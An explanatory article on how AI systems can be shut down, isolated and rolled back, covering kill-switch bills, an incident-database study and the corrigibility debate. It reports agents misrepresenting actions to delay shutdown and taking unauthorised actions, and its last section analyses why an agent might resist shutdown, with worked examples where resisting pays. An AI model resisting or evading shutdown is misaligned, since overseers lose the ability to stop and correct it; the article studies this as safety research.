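# Shutdown, tripwires, air-gapped testing and reversibility for AI systems

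## What stopping, isolating and undoing mean for an AI system

People who build and run AI systems have four main ways to keep control of them. Shutdown stops a system from running. A tripwire is a condition that triggers a stop or another safeguard as soon as the system meets it. Isolated testing keeps a system away from the outside world while its developers find out what it does. The strictest form uses an air gap, which means the system has no network connection. Reversibility is the degree to which people can restore an earlier state, including how quickly they can do it and how much money and effort that takes.

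Emergency stops are common on factory floors, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026), and the popular phrase "kill switch" brings them to mind. But an AI system usually doesn't have a single body or a single power supply, as a factory press does. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

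### Weights, instances and agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what text the model produces from a given input. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto computer chips and runs it. Each running copy is called an instance. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can start many instances, and ending one does not affect the weights or the other instances. "Switch off the model" can therefore mean ending one instance, closing one company's service, or ending every copy anywhere.

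An agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account, a database or a bank's payment system, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. An ordinary program, which developers call the harness, connects the model to the tools. The harness passes the task to the model, which writes a request, such as to send a certain email. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Tool access matters for safety because an agent's mistake can result in an action, such as a payment, rather than just text that a reader may ignore.

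A company that uses an agent often sends requests over the internet to the model's developer or a cloud firm instead of running the model itself. The developer or cloud firm runs many instances of the model in many data centres. The Indian Express points out that these facilities have backup systems to keep work going through an outage. Those systems would also keep the model running if someone cut the power to stop it.

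How hard it is to stop AI depends on how much of it has to be stopped. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that shutting down a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy" and that someone could do it by pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking the internet connection. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. Thierry Poibeau of France's national research centre notes in the same article that no one person can stop AI as a whole, because many companies run many different systems.

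The law professor Thinh Nguyen goes further in USA Today. He argues that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's, and that because a harness is a small program that can run anywhere, only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. That seems right at most for an agent whose harness already runs on machines outside its operator's control. A company that runs an agent on the company's own server can end the harness there, whatever model it uses.

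### Five things an operator can do

Suppose a company uses an agent to deal with its suppliers. The agent sends email, edits supplier records and pays invoices. National cyber agencies worry about similar cases. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario about a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Now suppose that one morning a garbled spreadsheet causes the company's agent to start replacing suppliers' bank details with wrong ones and paying invoices into the wrong accounts.

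A company can stop an AI system by ending its harness and any sub-agents it has started. This prevents new requests from going out, but payments already waiting at the bank still go through, and an email scheduled for noon is still sent. Ending these programs is therefore only part of reaching a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm.

Pausing an agent stops it from taking further action but keeps its working state in memory, so staff can inspect what it was doing and let it continue if the alarm was false. When staff only suspect a problem, a pause is more suitable than a full stop, which may destroy unfinished work and evidence of what went wrong. Like a full stop, a pause does not halt payments already on their way.

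To isolate the agent, the company revokes the agent's passwords and permissions, so it can no longer reach the mail server, the records or the bank. The agent may keep running and making requests, but they fail. Isolation can also be partial. For example, the company might cut off the agent's access to the bank but still let it read records.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of either the data or the agent. Restoring last night's supplier records repairs the bank details, while restoring last month's version of the agent helps if a recent update caused the fault. Neither can recall an email that has already been sent. Rollback also doesn't stop the agent, so if the company restores the records while the agent is still running, the agent may overwrite them again. The sensible order is to isolate the agent first, then cancel the waiting payments, then restore the records.

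When a company retires the agent, it stops the agent permanently by closing the agent's accounts and not starting it again. The model's weights normally survive this, because the developer owns them and uses them to serve other customers. Even a developer that retires a model from public service may keep the weights in storage, and someone who holds a copy can run the model again.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

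In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling an AI system into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes which outcomes it acts to bring about. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his four kinds of capability control: boxing (restricting contact between the system and the outside world), incentives (making cooperation serve the system's goals), stunting (limiting the system's abilities or information) and tripwires.

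Bostrom's list of capability control methods includes tripwires and boxing, and isolated testing is a form of boxing. The list has no separate entry for an off switch that a person presses or for reversibility, but both are also capability control, because they limit how long a system can act and how lasting its effects are, without trying to change its goals. Designing an agent that accepts the off switch is instead motivation selection, and it addresses the worry that an agent pursuing almost any goal might have reason to keep running.

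Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary aid and a supplement to motivation selection. His reasons depend on his subject, superintelligence, which is a system far more capable than people in practically every field. Such a system is useless if nothing can leave its box, and any channel that makes it useful also lets it affect the world. Its designers also could not be confident that a barrier invented by people would hold against something much cleverer than they are. Unless they plan to confine it forever, its goals will eventually determine what happens. He still thought the weaker methods were worth having where they combine well with others, but he warned that a physical box might encourage a false sense of security.

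*Superintelligence 13*, part of the guide to Bostrom's book, gives another reason for the same view. An unconstrained system from a less careful developer may overtake a contained one, so containment, like slowing down research, mostly buys time. The guide also suggests the opposite, that a controlled system might be nearly as useful as a trusted one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable position. Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, was not persuaded that turning a machine off should be so hard, and thought Bostrom had given too little attention to manual ways of cutting its power, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

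Clegg's objection is strong for a machine in a known place with a known power supply, but much weaker once the same model runs in many places. Bostrom's argument is weaker for something like the office agent. Withdrawing the agent's access to the bank works whatever goals it may have, as long as it has no other route to the money. This is an advantage because permissions are much easier to check than motives. A large part of the disagreement is about how far this advantage lasts as systems grow more capable.

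### The timing condition

All four means serve one condition. Start a clock at the moment the fault begins. The time to detect the fault, plus the time to decide on a stop, plus the time to carry it out, must come to less than the time until the harm becomes irreversible:

detection + decision + stop < time until irreversible

Suppose the bank holds each of the office agent's payments for 30 minutes, during which the company can cancel it. After that, the company gets the money back only if the recipient agrees to return it. A clerk reads the agent's activity log every 20 minutes, so a fault that begins just after she has looked goes unseen for 20 minutes. She then needs 5 minutes to be sure that something is wrong, 10 to reach the manager who can order a stop, and 2 to withdraw the agent's access and cancel the waiting payments. The total is 37 minutes, which is 7 minutes longer than the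 bank's hold. If the agent pays one invoice a minute, about seven payments have left by then.

A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two readings. The clerk is in time only when the wait is under 13 minutes, which is 65% of cases, and the other 35% cost the company money. The average wait is 10 minutes and the average total is 27, which is within the limit, but the average is the wrong figure to plan by because it doesn't show how often she is late.

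An automatic stop could replace her. A program checks every payment against a list of confirmed bank accounts and triggers a stop when the payment's account is not on the list. The check takes 5 seconds. The decision takes no time, because the company made it when it wrote the rule. Withdrawing access and cancelling the waiting payments takes another 10 seconds, so the whole process takes 15 seconds, within the limit of 30 minutes.

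The result changes with the action, even though the agent is the same. Assume that the program also checks emails and record edits as quickly as it checks payments:

| Action | Time until irreversible | Clerk, at worst 37 minutes | Automatic stop, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record, with old versions kept for 30 days | 30 days | In time | In time |
| Making a payment, with a 30-minute hold | 30 minutes | 7 minutes late | In time |
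| Sending an email, with no hold | None | Too late | Too late |

No reaction is fast enough to stop the email, so the company has to delay sending it. It could hold outgoing mail for five minutes, which would give the automatic stop enough time, but not the clerk. Or it could require a person to approve each email before it leaves, so that reaction speed no longer matters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends human approval for decisions, monitoring and interruption while the agent works, and auditing and reversibility afterwards. It recommends prior approval where an error would be costly or hard to reverse, and designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are.

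A tripwire shortens detection and can eliminate the time needed to decide. A prepared shutdown procedure shortens the last step, and reversibility extends the deadline. Isolated testing is meant to let the fault happen where it can do no outside harm, so that there is no deadline to miss. The system's speed also matters, and the agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. At ten payments a minute, the company would make about seventy payments during the clerk's 7 minutes.

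The condition can fail in several ways. Nobody may notice the fault. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the agent's actions leave logs that look legitimate, which delays detection, and the automatic stop above would miss a duplicate payment to the correct supplier. Somebody may notice but have no authority to act. When AI is built into business software, it can be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may stop it, as IT Brew notes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to settle who can stop an agent before they deploy it. The stop may also miss some copies. Papernot's example in NDTV is a self-copying program, which people would have to halt on every device at once. The British Cabinet Office gave a related reason for rejecting a national kill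 switch when it told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off". According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the government's argument is that others could host the same model elsewhere. The system may interfere, for instance by misrepresenting its actions in a way that delays a shutdown, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list as a risk. Or the agent's first faulty act may itself do the harm, as when it emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor.

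## What it takes to switch an AI system off

Many organisations that run AI agents have never checked whether they can stop one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security software, so it benefits from worrying results, but it was right to ask about testing, because somebody has to be able to shut an agent down and keep the means of doing so working.

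### Where a stop can act

To keep working, an agent needs its harness, the credentials and network connections the harness uses, the service that runs the model, a data centre, and the chips inside it. Different people control these, and removing any one of them stops some things but leaves others running.

Whoever operates the harness can end it like any other program. Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that this works whatever the model writes, because the model cannot carry out its own requests. A written refusal to stop has no effect unless the harness then carries out a request that interferes with the stop. However, ending the harness does not stop what runs outside it. The provider keeps running the model for other customers, and a sub-agent or scheduled job that the agent started on another machine also continues.

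Whoever issued the agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) can revoke them. For the office agent, the company controls access to its mail server and the bank controls access to payments. Revoking a key cuts off every copy of the agent that uses it, including copies that nobody has located. But the agent can still use any key that staff forgot about.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The advice is interim and formal guidance will replace it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. According to SC Magazine UK, the centre recommends giving each agent its own identity and limited credentials that expire quickly, and blocking all network connections except those on an approved list. These precautions also make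 an agent easier to stop. Staff can cut off an agent that has its own identity without locking out people who would otherwise share its account. An agent whose credentials expire quickly loses its access unless someone renews them. Restricting an agent to approved connections also leaves staff with fewer to close.

The centre also advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown to rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. For riskier uses, it recommends real-time monitoring and named people responsible for the agent. DIGIT quotes its warning "do not rely on prompting alone", so telling a model to stop when asked does not replace a control outside the model. The guidance distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves beforehand, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and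 agents that run without human review. An emergency stop probably matters most for the second kind, because someone who approves each action can simply refuse, and when nobody is watching, only an automatic trigger can activate the stop in time.

The model's provider can close one customer's account, withdraw one model or end its whole service. This affects every agent that depends on the model, wherever its harness runs, but a harness can switch to another provider, and copies of the weights held by others still work. A shutdown by the provider can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality.

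The owner of a data centre, often a cloud company rather than the model's developer, can cut the centre's power or network connection. This also stops the work of customers unconnected to the agent, but the provider's instances in other data centres keep running.

Some researchers want off switches built into AI chips. Perez cites James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) as an example. The general idea is that a chip works only while it holds a current authorisation, so whoever issues the authorisations can stop the chip by withholding the next one. Such a switch could stop a copy of a model that its developer no longer controls, but only if the copy runs on these chips, because older chips would keep working without authorisation.

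Stopping an AI system at a point further from the agent generally reaches more copies but also halts more unrelated work. No single person or company controls all these points, so Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop the system at each one.

### Stopping safely

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks of a stop as a practice that institutions have to set up, and thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads people into treating it as a device. He divides the practice into four parts: technical affordances (what people can interrupt, how quickly and with what side effects), interruption authority (who may order the stop), epistemic triggers (what evidence justifies it) and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence). He applies these to an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and agentic AI.

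All four questions have simple answers for an escalator. It has a red button, anyone may press it, and nobody needs expertise to see the danger. Yet on 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but they show that stopping a machine takes more than a working switch.

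Abruptly stopping a chemical plant to prevent an accident can cause one, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power may release them. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order until it reaches a safe state. Engineers also distinguish between immediate and controlled stops for ordinary machinery. A category 0 stop removes the power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power.

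Shutting a system down does not necessarily make it safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire and firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

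Stopping a software agent abruptly usually does little harm. An unfinished report, for example, just stays unfinished. It is more dangerous to stop an agent that is halfway through a change. If the office agent is moving supplier records to a new system and stops after deleting the old records but before saving the new ones, the company has neither. An abrupt stop is also dangerous when other things depend on the agent, such as an electricity supply that it balances. To reach a safe state, the operator has to complete or cancel the current change, cancel any tasks the agent has scheduled, and hand its duties to a person or a simpler program. Perez notes that many agents in use lack safeguards to contain a half-finished operation.

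A controlled stop also takes longer than an abrupt one, which leaves less time to prevent irreversible harm. If an agent is paying the wrong accounts, it is better to cut its bank access at once and tidy up afterwards, but if it is running a water supply, the operator may have to accept a slower stop.

Stopping a train also takes coordination, because a stopped train endangers the one behind it. On London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, assume there was danger. Today, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, so about thirteen of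 them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. People who stop an AI agent likewise need confirmation that it has stopped, and the people who depend on the agent need to know that too.

Agentic AI combines these difficulties, in Perez's view. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the owner of the computers can each stop only part of it. The firm responsible for the system largely judges the evidence against it, and may profit from keeping it running. The agent may also resist being stopped, or stop when it shouldn't. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs a reliable check on who is giving it.

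### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez tested his account on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed these questions in advance, but he wrote the rules for settling disagreements after looking at a preview of 200 incidents. He judged the hard cases himself. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

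In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. For example, he recorded no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. In the other 241 incidents, private organisations such as developers stopped the system in 76, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

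He also asked why the other 972 systems had kept running. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In 632 a stop was possible but absent, and Perez recorded what was missing. It was legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use, and technical if somebody would have had to build the means. The gap was legal in 506 cases and technical in 126, but the proportions varied widely:

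| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that does not act by itself | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

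The overall finding that most gaps are legal therefore comes largely from cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. The gap was usually technical for agentic systems, but only 35 incidents involved them. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic. Only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, which is very little evidence about systems like the office agent.

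The coding has weaknesses too. Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak. The two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of 5.

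The division into legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because Perez has no measure of how far the models agreed on it. His rules also classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, even though he recorded that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. Giving that obstacle more weight would move many cases into the technical category. Finally, the database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news, so the 80% figure does not show how often attempts to stop AI systems fail in general.

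### The law in October 2026

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use a system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and policing. Providers must let a human overseer interrupt these systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think that it presents a risk. But the Act does not specify what evidence justifies pressing the button or when the system may restart, and no public authority can order anyone to press it, though authorities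 can take systems off the market. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider does not comply. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

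South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020, in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to activate one that it never built. Perez doubts that the provision would work in an emergency, because no dedicated body is responsible for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require a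 suspension themselves.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Moran introduced in Congress as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, is much more detailed. It would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at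 least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and the pursuit of a goal that neither developer nor operator intended, so the Secretary could act before such harm occurred.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill clearly answers Perez's questions about what can be stopped, who may order it and on what evidence. It is weaker on whose knowledge counts, since the company has no right to be heard before the order, and it sets no conditions for restarting the system.

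The bill's definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill's supporters cited the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during a test, so the exclusion might cover it. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached outside systems, but the bill would be better if it made this explicit.

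Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

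None of these bills had become law by early October. Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a separate Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing.

### The dispute over a mandated switch

Supporters of a legal duty argue that companies should not get to choose whether their AI systems can be switched off. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, tells ITPro that a mandatory switch would set a minimum standard for emergencies, though it would not make AI secure by itself. Customers could then rely on controls they can verify instead of on a vendor's assurances. The Kiteworks survey offers some support, since it suggests that many organisations do not test whether they can stop their systems when nothing requires them to.

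Critics answer that there is no single switch to mandate. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a good argument against promising to switch off AI as a whole, but a weaker one against the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers each large company's own system. Ted Lieu justifies the bill in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, by citing unauthorised hacks by closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Developers are best placed to stop models of this kind. The bill would do much less about a model whose weights other people already hold.

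Attackers could also target a shutdown switch. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Someone who took over an AI provider's shutdown controls could similarly disable them, or use them to cut off every customer at once. A company that runs a model on computers it controls can already turn it off, so a legal duty to maintain and test that ability would give attackers little new to exploit. Requiring a switch in every chip would be far more dangerous, because whoever captured the system that issues authorisations might be able to stop computers around the world.

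Governments could misuse the power as well. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June, it disclosed no specific national security finding, according to Perez. Researchers at the University of Surrey responded with a paper on the "foreign kill switch", the danger that another country cuts off access to AI that people depend on. They advise Britain to run advanced AI locally and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to companies instead of the government, but companies lose money when they switch a system off.

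A better reply is that the government acted in June under export controls, without a kill switch law. Rejecting the bills would leave that power in place, whereas a statute could limit it. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act partly meets this standard by defining the incidents that justify an order and allowing an appeal to a court. But a mistaken order could still do most of its damage before a judge saw the evidence.

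The economic objection is that a sudden shutdown would interrupt all the work that depends on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns of "economic harm if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Stops in other industries have had lasting costs. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

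Paul asks whether doctors will have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the duty would normally fall on the large company that supplies the model, but the doctor would still lose the software if that company had to shut the model down. The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A backup helps only if the doctor's software works with it, and someone has to test that in advance. Guccione expects smaller companies to have the most trouble, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. He advises organisations to list the processes that rely on each model and to prepare a fallback for the most important ones.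 They need fallbacks whether or not Congress acts, since a provider can also have an outage, go bankrupt or withdraw a model for its own reasons.

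## Why an AI agent might resist being switched off

A shutdown procedure that works on ordinary software may fail if an AI agent interferes with it. Since at least 2008, some researchers have argued that a capable agent would have a reason to interfere even if nobody had designed it to. Critics reply that this argument relies on doubtful assumptions about what agents learn and how they choose.

Both sides in this debate use words such as "goal" and "prefer" to describe behaviour. For example, an agent has the goal of paying invoices if it reliably chooses actions that lead to payment, even if it feels nothing about invoices or about being switched off.

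### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite the incentives that rational agents have by default to resist. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
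- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes, including when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because developers might reject an agent that stops reliably but does poor work, and instead build a useful one that is hard to stop. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

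Resistance to shutdown becomes a problem when an AI agent can predict a shutdown and has tools that could affect it. Many systems don't raise this problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about the people who could shut it down and no means of stopping them, so it couldn't resist whatever its goals were.

### Staying on as a means to an end

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued from economic theory that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his argument and Nick Bostrom's later version, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to Bostrom, some things help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation seems to be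 one of these things. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent may resist being switched off even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

The argument is that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays on, so it will probably try to avoid being shut down.

Being switched off does not always hinder an agent's goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the task may be complete, that another system may take over, or that the goal may itself favour stopping when someone with authority asks. For example, switching off a company's invoice-paying agent in the evening, after the last payment, does not hinder its goal, whereas switching it off at noon with 60 invoices unpaid does, unless someone else pays them.

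The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters claim. For agents with randomly selected desires, he found only biases towards certain choices, with no guarantee that an agent would make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that the argument doesn't need random desires. If a goal requires the agent to run for some length of time, shutting it down earlier must reduce how much of the goal it achieves. That is true, but it shows only the direction of the incentive, and the paper concedes that an incentive of unknown size does not predict what an agent will do.

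How much an agent would gain by staying on matters because it may have other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent's goals from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An artificial agent might likewise have the goal of respecting its operators' wishes, so staying on may serve one of its goals without serving its goals overall.

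Suppose the office agent's goals give it 1 point for each invoice it pays and take away 100 points for disobeying an instruction to stop. With 60 invoices unpaid, it would gain at most 60 points by resisting and lose 100, so it stops. With 1,000 unpaid, it could gain up to 1,000 points, so it resists. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that agents have many goals and still worry that an agent will disobey when it has enough to gain.

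Thorstad replies that an agent often has good reason to stop when the stakes are highest. His main question is whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would defeat many goals, including paying suppliers, since no suppliers would be left. An agent would resist only if it cared nothing about human welfare and wishes, or had other goals that outweighed them. Bostrom's thesis doesn't show that agents will be like this.

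A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that a catastrophe would not defeat every goal. Marvin Minsky, for example, imagined an agent that turns the whole planet, including its people, into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. An agent might also fail to realise that its actions will be catastrophic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It concedes that the idea has limited predictive power, but suggests that the idea will predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of near-absolute power. The dispute depends on which goals agents will have and how much weight each will carry, and reasoning about goals in general cannot settle that.

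Most reasons for stopping an agent are also far less serious than extinction. An agent that sends money to the wrong accounts isn't threatening a catastrophe, so its other goals may give it little reason to stop. Thorstad's reply is therefore weaker for everyday shutdowns than for the extreme ones he discusses.

An agent could also learn to treat staying on as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down. Steps towards shutting down are useful only as a means to that goal. If the agent learns to treat each step as rewarding in itself, it may never shut down, so that it can keep taking such steps.

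### An agent with a button

Thornley makes the argument more precise by considering an agent with a shutdown button. The agent shuts down immediately if someone presses the button and continues otherwise. It can Leave the button alone, try to Prevent people from pressing it, or try to Cause them to press it (Thorstad calls this last option Press). Prevent makes pressing less likely than Leave does, and Cause makes it more likely.

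Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- It is indifferent when probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are consistent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
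- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.

He proves that such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the outcome where nobody presses the button, and Cause if it prefers the outcome where somebody does.

Suppose the agent's goals give shutdown a value of 40, and the chance of pressing is 10% after Prevent, 50% after Leave and 90% after Cause. The table shows the average value of each option when continuing is worth 100 and when it is worth only 20:

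| Option | Chance of pressing | Average value if continuing is worth 100 | Average value if continuing is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 94 | 22 |
| Leave | 50% | 70 | 30 |
| Cause | 90% | 46 | 38 |

Leave is never the best option in this table. All three options tie only when continuing is also worth 40, and then the agent has no reason to tamper. The proof doesn't depend on these numbers, because the agent only has to rank the outcomes.

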